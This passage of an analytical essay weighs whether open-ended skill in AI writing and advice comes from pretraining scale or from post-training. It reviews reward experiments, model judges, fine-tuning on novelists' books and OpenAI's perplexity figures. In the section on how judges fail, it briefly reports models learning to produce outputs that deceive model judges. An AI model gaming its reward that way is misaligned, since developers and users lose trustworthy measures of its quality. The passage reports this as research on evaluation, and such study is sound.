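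The experiment also compares the effects of training and scale, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge. Before training, Qwen3-4B's stories beat those of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 12% of the time and those of the 14-billion-parameter model 2% of the time. After training, they won 40% and 28% of the time. The better reward made up for much of the difference in size, but the larger models stayed ahead. These results also suggest that good rewards make a bigger model more valuable, because larger models benefit more from the same training. The trained version beat its own starting point in 55% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and in 75% at 14 billion.

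Motwani and colleagues also tested the method on health advice, using HealthBench, a set of health conversations with detailed grading criteria. The score improved by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. On the part of the benchmark whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed, the method gained 25.4% and the fixed rubric 7.5%. Advice matters more to the dispute than short stories do, but this result is less informative than it looks because the researchers built their 13 training criteria from the benchmark's own grading rubrics, and many of those criteria are close to checkable. One example is whether a reply lists all the side effects of a treatment it suggests. A reply could meet that criterion without noticing that the patient is mainly afraid of surgery.

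### Human writing as the standard

A reward can also be based on a real author's next chapter. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) gave a model an outline of a novel, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The model reasoned and then wrote a detailed plan for the next chapter. Gurung and Lapata used a frozen copy of the model to measure how probable the author's actual chapter was with and without the plan.

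The reward depends on perplexity, which is $e^L$ for an average loss of $L$ per token. If $L_0$ is the loss on the real chapter without the plan and $L_1$ the loss with it, the percentage improvement is

$$I = 100\left(1 - \frac{e^{L_1}}{e^{L_0}}\right).$$

A plan earns no reward if $I$ is below 0.05, half the reward from 0.05 to 1, nine-tenths from 1 to 2, and the full reward from 2 up. Even small gains per token add up over a chapter. An improvement of 1% lowers the loss by about 0.01 per token, or 30 over 3,000 tokens, which makes the author's chapter $e^{30}$ (about ten trillion) times more probable.

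In effect, this turns the theoretical case for pretraining into a reward. A plan scores well only if it anticipates the author's choices, just as a model lowers its loss by anticipating an editor's cuts. The training set was about a thousand chapters from 22 recent novels. People who compared the resulting chapters in pairs preferred those written from the trained model's plans on almost every measure, and the advantage was larger in science fiction and fantasy. The frozen copy wrote the chapters, so the improvement must have come from the plans. But the synopsis already specified what would happen next, so the model didn't have to make one of a novelist's hardest choices. A plan better than the author's would also have received a lower reward than one that matched it.

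In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used expert writing to correct the model judge. They removed a section from a well-written research paper, had a model write a replacement, and asked leading 2026 models which version was better. The judges chose the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judges used an ordinary rubric written by a model, they chose the model's version every time.

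The rubrics explained much of this. They listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a replacement that retold the whole paper scored higher than an author's text that deliberately left things out. The researchers then had another model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics to raise the expert's score relative to the model's. On papers held back for testing, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded concise writing and careful selection. They also seem to measure quality rather than just signs of human authorship, because the human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for the best-written papers and only 0.37 for the worst-written.

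In small blind tests of sections written for their own papers, the researchers preferred a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on such rubrics to its starting version by 16 to 2. For continuations of published stories, the result was 19 to 1. The researchers were testing their own method, and they didn't compare the trained model with the expert authors in these tests.

The same recipe barely worked on Wikipedia articles. The model's score rose from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale where the human text scores 10, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without the training. Li and colleagues blame a judge that was too weak. The model received only the article's title and a section heading, so missing knowledge may also have contributed. Training with a rubric can't supply facts the model never learned, though it can teach the model to leave out needless ones.

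### Fine-tuning on an author's books

All these methods need some way to score an attempt, whereas fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, needs only good text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested fine-tuning on literary prose, with both expert and general readers.

The researchers asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree in creative writing, to produce excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. In a second condition, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI excerpts, without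 knowing which was which, based on faithfulness to the author's style and on writing quality.

The study reports odds ratios, which divide the odds that the AI excerpt wins by the odds that the human excerpt wins. If readers pick the AI excerpt with probability $p$, the ratio is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$. The squaring makes preferences look stronger than they are, so the table also gives $p$. Brackets show 95% intervals.

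| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Chose AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA, style | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 29% | 8.16 (4.69–14.2) | 74% |
| MFA, quality | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% |
| General, style | 1.06 (0.90–1.25) | 51% | 16.65 (13.03–21.28) | 80% |
| General, quality | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both style and quality. The change on quality, from 27% to 58%, matters more here because imitating a style partly means copying surface habits. But the study compared the AI with skilled imitators of Han Kang and Rushdie, so it doesn't show that readers would prefer the AI's prose to the authors' own. The instructions also specified the content in detail, so neither the AI nor the imitators had to decide what was worth writing about.

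This result strongly supports imitation as a source of open-ended skill. Fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, on text that people wrote, without a reward or a judge. Experts rejected the prose of three leading assistants, but accepted prose from one of them after a little fine-tuning.

The result also weakens the case that better writing needs more scale. The base model stayed the same, and fine-tuning used little text. The median cost per author was $81, including $3 to generate text. At $25 per million tokens for fine-tuning, that implies about three million tokens, compared with the ten trillion that Ord attributes to GPT-4's pretraining. Within the study, models fine-tuned on more of an author's text did not get better results.

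These results are still compatible with the view that judgment comes from scale. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-4o, which was already a very large pretrained model, and a small one might have learned much less from the same books. GPT-4o may also have read many of the books in pretraining. Its post-training could then have suppressed styles that fine-tuning restored, which would explain why the amount of text made no difference. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and experts had disliked the prompted excerpts partly for their density of clichés. Fine-tuning may therefore have removed an assistant's habits, which is a smaller achievement than teaching a model to write. To distinguish the two, researchers could fine-tune models of several sizes on authors who first published after the models' training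 data ended.

### How judges fail

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained against judges that reason before scoring could earn high scores by learning to produce outputs that deceive model judges, including the judge on a popular benchmark. Biddulph had suggested letting the reward model reason to protect against reward hacking, so this result is a serious problem for his side. Gains confirmed only by model judges, including all of Bhaskar and colleagues' scores for chat and writing, also need confirmation from people.

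Judges also often make mistakes about creative writing even when they aren't being gamed. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) built a judge for stories, using more than 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had compared and further pairs on which several leading models agreed. The judge matched human judgments 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Whether 68% is good enough depends on the kind of error. If the mistakes were random and independent, a majority of seven verdicts on the same pair would be right about 85% of the time, and training would average out much of the noise. But a judge that always mistakes thorough coverage for quality will give the same wrong verdict all seven times, and training will push the model towards longer and duller work. The preference for AI-written paper sections over expert ones looks like a consistent error of this kind.

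Some of the missing 32% comes from readers disagreeing with each other rather than from errors by the judge. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two readers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. When readers in the book study judged the quality of prompted AI prose against human prose, kappa was 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers and only 0.08 among the general readers. The general readers agreed so little that no judge could consistently match their verdicts.

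In the same study, general readers slightly preferred the prompted AI's prose to the human writers', while experts picked it barely a quarter of the time. Even a reward model that predicted general readers' choices perfectly would therefore reinforce prose that experts usually reject. Developers who want expert writing have to include experts' choices in the reward, or use experts' own texts as Li, Jin and colleagues did.

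### Why training on preferences narrows a model

Even an accurate reward can make a model's work more uniform. The earlier formula for reward training multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a model is equally likely to open a story in three ways, and a judge scores them 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, differences that readers might hardly notice. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained model will choose the third opening 87% of the time, the second 12% and the first less than 2%.

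Motwani and colleagues measured something similar during training by tracking entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Training on a fixed rubric cut entropy to 73% of its starting value, and some of the stories repeated phrases or contained stray words in other languages. With the changing rubric, entropy fell only to 93%. In the earlier comparison of fiction by models and professional writers, post-training also made the models' stories more predictable than those of their base versions.

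Style can also drift away from human writing while the reward rises. In the experiment with published stories, the human authors' sentences averaged 17 words and the untrained model's 13. Training on the expert-based rubrics raised the model's average to 27 words and nearly tripled its rubric score. Adding a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, paragraphs and punctuation brought the average down to 20 words without changing the rubric score. This reverses the usual problem, since a mechanical check corrected a flaw that the model judge's scores did not reflect.

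None of these measurements tracks how many different ideas a model produces. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which relying on AI for creative writing made the work more alike as a whole, but that research studied finished assistants and doesn't isolate the effect of a preference reward. Loss of variety would matter for advice as much as for fiction. If a model has learned to respond with sympathy whenever a student fails a test, it will let down the student who needs help preparing for a retake on Monday, and an average preference score will barely reflect that failure.

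### Recognizing good work and producing it

Nearly every reward in these experiments came from a pretrained model, so Biddulph's side has to admit that the reward draws on what the judge learned from human text. This is also a problem for McLaughlin's side, because a base model may recognize much better work than it usually produces. If so, open-ended skill could keep improving after pretraining stops.

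Motwani and colleagues tested whether that difference exists. They had a model write several stories for the same prompt, compare them in pairs and pick the best. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories to be better than single attempts. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one. This supports Biddulph's remark about telling good fiction from bad. When the same model then served as its own judge in training, the only outside help was the list of criteria, so most of the gain must have come from the model using its existing ability to recognize good stories to learn to write them.

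That account doesn't fit the work on research papers. The judges there preferred the models' prose to the experts', so training a writer on their judgments would have taught it a bad preference. Expert text was needed to correct the judges first, but the correction changed only their instructions, not their parameters. Once the rubric covered selection and economy, strong judges could tell the experts' writing from the models'. They seem to have already had this ability but not to have used it unprompted.

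Even with the learned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B ranked a model's stories and Wikipedia sections above the human originals, while more capable judges ranked the human work higher. The judges differed in post-training as well as pretraining, so this can't show that pretraining alone made the difference. But it suggests that better instructions can't fully make up for a weak judge.

Preference rewards are a mixed case because a reward model learns both from pretraining and from thousands of human choices that may not appear in any pretraining text. Bhaskar and colleagues found that results depended heavily on which reward model they used, but this doesn't show how much of a good reward model's judgment comes from those choices and how much from pretraining.

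Better writing alone can't settle the question, since both accounts predict it. A more informative experiment would ask a model to rank pairs of human-written texts before and after reward training, and compare its rankings with those of experts. If the model wrote better but ranked the pairs no better, training had only taught it to apply its existing judgment to its writing. If its rankings improved too, training had improved its judgment. None of these studies reports that comparison.

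The answer would matter most to a company with a frozen base model. If rewards only transfer the model's existing judgment into its writing, the gains will run out once the model writes about as well as it can judge. To improve the model further, the company would need a better judge or a standard from outside the model, such as expert text, new human choices or the real-world outcomes that Silver and Sutton favour.

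## Did pretraining gains slow after 2024?

The stall claim matters in practice only if base models stop improving, and by the end of 2024 many people thought they had stopped. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In December, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had left the company earlier that year, said at the NeurIPS research conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computing power kept growing but the supply of internet data to train on did not.

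OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a cool reception, partly because readers had expected better writing from it. In *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn't call it that* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee treated the model as the long-awaited GPT-5 and as a demonstration of both the power and the limits of pretraining. Meta's Llama 4 followed in April and did worse. According to The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*, the release was delayed several times, included manipulated benchmark results, and disappointed developers.

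In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, the machine-learning author Andriy Burkov concluded from these two releases that making a model larger no longer helps unless its developer also trains it to reason with reinforcement learning. He added that this training works only where something can score the result. He advised businesses outside mathematics, logic, code and factual search to start collecting their own data, since improvements in general-purpose models would no longer threaten them.

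GPT-5, released that August, seemed to confirm the change of direction. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5. Sutskever later described 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling" that was giving way to another age of research. But Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, which quotes him, points out that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

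### Fewer large models, lower returns or higher costs

People who said that pretraining had slowed could have meant that laboratories were training fewer large models, that larger models were improving less than the earlier trend predicted, or that large models cost too much to offer to the public. Only the second would suggest that pretraining itself was approaching a limit. A laboratory that has put its computers to other uses can return to pretraining, and one that can't afford to run its best model can wait for better chips.

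There is good evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed. One source is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, and another is Mark Chen's interview with Kantrowitz on the day GPT-4.5 was released. When asked why the model had taken so long, Chen said the company had been "really largely focused on developing the reasoning paradigm".

The evidence for falling returns is weaker, and the idea is easy to misunderstand. Researchers usually describe the effect of scale with a formula such as

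$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the log-perplexity, $C$ the computation spent on pretraining, $E$ a floor that no model can get below, and $A$ and $\alpha$ constants fitted to earlier models. Each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same fraction. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, values chosen only for illustration. A laboratory that starts from a loss of 0.91 would reach about 0.83 with ten times the computation, 0.76 with a hundred times and 0.71 with a thousand times. Every step costs ten times as much as the last and lowers the loss by less, even though the formula holds perfectly.

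So GPT-4.5 could have disappointed its users and still matched the trend exactly. Chen said it did match the trend, which OpenAI had projected from all its earlier models, and told Kantrowitz that the company was "seeing the same returns". He gave no figures, and he was promoting a product that day. His "order of magnitude" also seems to include efficiency gains, so GPT-4.5 may have used less than ten times GPT-4's computation. When Kantrowitz asked about reports that OpenAI had needed to stop and restart the training run, Chen replied that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4 and its reasoning models.

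Llama 4 is poor evidence of falling returns, because Meta's own figures suggest a problem with how it was trained. According to The Decoder, an internal Meta memo from early 2026 rated Avocado, a newer base model, as ten times more compute-efficient than Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, and a hundred times more compute-efficient than Behemoth, a much larger one. Those figures imply that Behemoth was a tenth as efficient as Maverick, so its results show little about what a well-trained model of its size could do.

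Cost was an obstacle for GPT-4.5. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times its prices for GPT-4o. At launch, OpenAI warned that it might not keep offering the model to developers. Less than two months later, it announced that it would stop doing so in July 2025 and recommended the much cheaper GPT-4.1 instead.

Hardware explains part of that cost. A very large model has to be spread over many chips, and it runs fast only if those chips can exchange data quickly. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, Nesov, an outsider to these companies, forecasts that OpenAI will have to wait for a coming generation of Nvidia machines before it can offer all its users models as large as its 2026 pretraining budget would justify. He thinks Nvidia's customers will install most of those machines only in 2029, while Google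 and Anthropic will reach that stage in 2026 or 2027 with Google's own chips.

Better base models have since become cheaper to use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* prices GPT-6.2 Astra, its new top model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a ninth of GPT-4.5's input price and a quarter of its output price. Prices may not reflect OpenAI's costs, and a model that reasons at length uses more tokens per answer. Still, the cost problem that ended developers' access to GPT-4.5 has not kept OpenAI from selling a model with a much stronger base.

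### What OpenAI's own measurements show

Until late 2026, outsiders could judge pretraining only from finished products, which reflect both the base model and post-training. On 22 November, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards in Jakub Pachocki's post on perplexity and intelligence. Every model predicted the same test text, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of its training data.

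The next table gives the values that OpenAI and Microsoft have stated in words. The last column converts each loss $L$ into an average probability, $e^{-L}$.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 0.40 |
| MAI-2 Base, from Microsoft | 0.819 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 0.47 |

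The chart also covers the models in between. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The exception in those years is GPT-4.5, which he notes scores about the same as GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. He thinks improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. Perplexity drops by a very large amount between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and drops further for a model that OpenAI has so far used only internally.

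The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08. The fall from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 was 0.15, nearly twice as much. Most of the larger fall came within one year, after almost three years of little change.

A rise in average probability (the geometric mean) from 0.40 to 0.47 implies a proportionally larger gain on the harder tokens, because most tokens in a program, like most in prose, are easy to predict. Suppose both models give 70% of the tokens a probability of 0.95. All the improvement then comes from the other 30%, where the average probability would rise from 0.054 to 0.089. The harder tokens are also the ones that reflect a programmer's decisions, such as which function to call or what to test first.

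In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes textbooks on language models, interprets the same chart more optimistically than Mowshowitz does. Raschka says he argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving but had become boring, while reinforcement learning on checkable rewards got most of the attention. Results from the 2026 models support his view of the long run. For 2025, his claim depends on GPT-4.5, because the base models behind OpenAI's main products that year predicted code about as well as GPT-4 had.

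The flat stretch may reflect a few pretraining runs and many rounds of post-training, since a company can build several products on one base model. It therefore doesn't show that OpenAI tried to improve its base models for three years and failed. GPT-4.5 is the one clear attempt at a much larger model in that period, and it lowered the loss. Together with Chen's account and the price, this suggests that OpenAI could have had better base models in 2025 but chose cheaper ones.

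Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. OpenAI therefore came close to running the experiment that the stall claim describes, since it held its base models' quality nearly constant, by this measure, while improving everything else.

### Could the shape of the curve be an artefact?

According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured its models produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts it, but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text. Testing every model on the same files reduces the problem of a small sample, because an unusually hard file raises all the scores together and largely cancels out when models are compared. The sample could still be unrepresentative if later models happened to train on more code of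 the same kind.

Mowshowitz reports a more specific concern, that the published figures may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has about 100,000 different tokens, and OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about 200,000, for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, so the same total loss gives a higher average per token. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's total loss on it is 910, an average of 0.91. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens and the model predicts the file exactly as well, the average rises to 0.96.

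If the figures weren't corrected for the switch, newer models would therefore look worse than they are, which could hide some real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The switch can't explain the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, says that Microsoft's model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's. He suggests that laboratories instead report bits per byte, which divides the total surprise by the length of the file rather than the number of tokens. In the example, both versions come to 0.33 bits per byte.

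Microsoft's result also makes it less likely that the fall comes from something peculiar to OpenAI's training data. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested MAI-2 Base on the same code, and Suleyman put its score of 0.819 in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. If OpenAI's models had improved only because they were trained on more and more code by OpenAI's engineers, another company's model would have been unlikely to match them. The check is not fully independent, since the two companies work closely together and Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test set a special case.

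For judgment, the choice of training text matters more than any of this. OpenAI measured how well its models predict code, and a developer can improve that by training on more code and fewer letters, essays and novels. Raschka expects further gains from unglamorous work such as setting the share of code in the mix. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the comparison because, Pachocki explains, their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general abilities. He concedes that this is a weakness of the metric, and says he published the code figures because OpenAI now relies on them most.

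A change in the mix could account for part of the fall, but probably not all of it, since the newer models also improved at mathematics and cybersecurity. The published series doesn't show how much better the 2026 models are at predicting a columnist's reply or an editor's cuts.

Even if loss fell on every kind of text, that would not show what users gain. Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS caution that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Mowshowitz accepts that breakthroughs in mathematics arrived with the model whose loss was 0.76, but doubts that the lower loss must have caused them. Nearly everything about these models improves over time, so any two measures of them will tend to move together. Pachocki grants that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't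 know which.

The unknown floor also makes it hard to say how large the improvement was. If the floor is 0.5, OpenAI removed 37% of the loss that remained above it between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. If the floor is 0.7, it removed 71%. The formula for the effect of scale makes the difference starker. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the computation needed to get from one loss to the other with unchanged methods is

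$$\left(\frac{0.91 - E}{0.76 - E}\right)^{10}$$

times the original amount. This comes to about 95 times for a floor of 0.5, which a company might manage over several years, and about 276,000 times for a floor of 0.7, which would mean that better methods did most of the work. Raschka says he would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help to settle the matter. Pachocki adds that progress will appear to slow as models get near the floor, while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in ability, so a future plateau in log-perplexity could be misleading too.

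### Why base models improved again

OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that automate some of the research. Pachocki writes that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* similarly attributes the model to years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Neither account separates the effect of more computation from that of better methods, or the effect of better data from that of better model design.

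Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of data and design on pretraining progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They then trained small models on different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with 2025 data or the reverse. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, rather than their log-perplexity, which would have been misleading because a model tends to do best on text like its own training data.

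Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Since the two mostly worked independently, together they would cut it by a factor of about 44. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection draws on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers trained a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model's performance.

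These results may not apply to the models that people use. Patel and Han's largest runs used $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. They point out that a small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully selected text, while a large one can absorb much more text of mixed quality. Strict filtering can even harm a large model, because it leaves less text and forces the developer to repeat it many times. They also think better model design helped mainly by letting developers use more computation. Very large training runs tend to break down in ways that small ones don't, so experiments with small models can't measure this benefit.

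Their benchmarks also matter for judgment, because text that raises scores on multiple-choice questions may not teach a model to give advice. A classifier that selects for such scores might keep encyclopedia articles and discard an advice column about a brother and sister quarreling over a loan. If data is the main source of progress, which abilities improve will depend largely on what developers count as good data, and measuring log-perplexity on code won't reveal what they chose.

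Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from. They warn that pretraining progress would stall if such text adds little, because developers can filter a fixed supply of human writing only so far, but they stress that they have no particular reason to expect this. They also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that automated researchers could speed up work on training data by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results.

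### What other laboratories have disclosed

Few other companies have published anything comparable. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to do so, though he noted that Anthropic's recent stock market listing restricted what it could disclose before mid-December. Besides its score on OpenAI's code, Microsoft has described its methods in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). Its team chose among pretraining designs by how well they scale, and the first resulting model has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. According to Meta's memo on Avocado, the tenfold and hundredfold savings came from better data, changes in the training method and improvements to the underlying technology.

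The most detailed public figures come from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports the losses of four Magic models, each trained with roughly ten times as much computation as the one before. Magic tested them on private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to mathematics problems. The losses below are in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column shows DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open base model from China.

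| Test text | About $10^{21}$ operations | About $10^{22}$ | About $10^{23}$ | About $10^{24}$ | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.202 |
| Research papers | 0.527 | 0.463 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 0.404 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.890 | 0.770 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 0.678 |

Magic says it matched DeepSeek's model on code with about a fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of about half a million dollars. It credits the saving to dozens of changes in model design, optimization, training objective and data selection. Magic asked an outside firm to check the rival models' scores, but it reported its own model's scores itself, and it has an obvious interest in looking efficient.

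If the figures hold up, they somewhat reduce the worry about code. From the smallest model to the largest, the loss fell by 21% on code and by 27% on research papers, so scale helped with technical prose at least as much as with programs. Magic's advantage over DeepSeek in computation was also nearly the same on both, at about 48-fold and 45-fold. But research papers are closer to code than most writing is, and Magic gave less weight to local news, sport and facts about well-known people. It tracks its losses in 167 subject areas because improving one can mean neglecting another.

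The table also contains a hint of diminishing returns. On code, the loss fell by 0.024 and 0.020 in the first two steps but by only 0.008 in the last. The steps may not be exactly equal, since the last took about eight times as much computation as the one before, and a loss nearing its floor would slow in the same way. Magic's third model had already matched a rival that used about fifty times as much computation, so Magic gained more from improving its methods than from adding computation.

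Progress at other companies looks slower. Magic estimates from their publications that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is 2.5 times as efficient as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. These gains are far smaller than the ones Magic claims for itself.

The evidence fits a pause at OpenAI better than a limit to pretraining. From 2023 to 2025, the company put most of its effort into reasoning and sold products whose base models had barely improved since GPT-4, at least at predicting code. GPT-4.5 had a better base model, but OpenAI found it too expensive to keep offering to developers. In 2026, the company's base models improved faster than before. McLaughlin was right that companies had stopped shipping larger models, but this was temporary.

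The next pause in pretraining gains might be deliberate. Pachocki thinks that AI systems could produce many advances in pretraining as early as 2027, too quickly for research on monitoring and control to keep up. He proposes that laboratories agree on a level of log-perplexity, alongside other measures, that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. PYMNTS notes that he didn't name a first limit or a date. If laboratories adopted such a limit, base models would stop improving once they reached it, and any further progress in writing or advice would have to come from post-training.

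## What happened to writing, advice and interpretation as pretraining slowed and then sped up?

OpenAI's base models barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, at least at predicting code, and then improved rapidly in 2026, up to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. So the company's releases are a rough test of the claim that judgment stalls when pretraining does.

If open-ended skill depended on the base model alone, OpenAI's models should have made little progress at writing, advice and professional work from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from a temporary bump at GPT-4.5, and then improved quickly during 2026. If post-training can improve such work by itself, skills should have risen in the earlier period wherever OpenAI worked on them, and may have fallen where it didn't. If both stages contribute, skills should have risen in both periods, but more in 2026.

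### Professional work and advice in the flat years

The clearest evidence against the idea that performance stayed flat comes from GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of more than 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, basing each on real work such as a legal brief, a customer support conversation or a nursing care plan. Experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which.

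The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025) matched or beat the professional in 38.8% of comparisons and GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) did so in 70.9%. This 32-point gain came in four months when OpenAI's base models were barely improving by the published measure.

Some of that gain probably doesn't come from better judgment. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as reaching expert level on "well-specified tasks", whose instructions state what the client wants. Much of the remaining work is getting the figures right and producing a usable spreadsheet or set of slides. OpenAI also reported that 6.2% of GPT-5.2's answers to a sample of ChatGPT requests contained an error, down from 8.8% for GPT-5.1, though other AI models checked the answers. A lawyer comparing two briefs would prefer the one with fewer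 errors even if its arguments were no better chosen. But deciding what belongs in a brief is part of the task, so at least some of the 32-point gain probably came from doing that better.

Health advice improved in the flat years too. HealthBench, which Motwani and colleagues used in their experiments, contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria by which a model grades each reply. When OpenAI released the benchmark in May 2025, it reported scores of 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3, a reasoning model released about a year after GPT-4o.

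A near-doubling in score is hard to reconcile with the idea that advice stays at GPT-4's level until someone trains a larger model. But many of HealthBench's criteria are close to checkable, and a longer reply has more chances to meet each one, so a model could raise its score by being thorough. Thoroughness helps a worried patient up to a point, but after that it makes the most important sentence harder to find.

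GPT-4o also became more persuasive without more pretraining between the two versions tested in the British conversation study. Of the evidence from these years, that comparison comes closest to holding the base model fixed.

### Writing went up, then down

Writing has a more uneven history. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The following week, Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* gave one journalist's early impression that it was "clearly superior" to OpenAI's earlier models at both creative writing and coding.

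Users complained for weeks that GPT-5.2's prose was harder to read than that of earlier models, and someone raised the complaint with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a meeting with developers on 26 January 2026. He replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). He added that later versions of GPT-5 would "hopefully" be much better at writing than GPT-4.5 had been.

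His choice of GPT-4.5 as the standard fits the claim that judgment comes from pretraining at scale, and McLaughlin would have predicted it. The model was eleven months old by then, but it was still OpenAI's reference point for good prose, and it had the best base model the company had released.

According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, however, Altman said OpenAI had put coding and reasoning first, and he attributed the weaker writing to limited resources rather than a permanent direction. If he is right, OpenAI could have gotten better writing from the same base model by directing its effort differently. But he was defending a product, and it is easier to admit choosing other priorities than to admit needing a larger model. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* took the episode as support for the common view that language models were reaching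 a plateau.

Professionals rated GPT-5.2's work far more highly than GPT-5's, but ordinary users found its prose worse. A base model that had hardly changed can't explain both results, so some of the difference must come from post-training, or from how long and in what way the models reason before answering.

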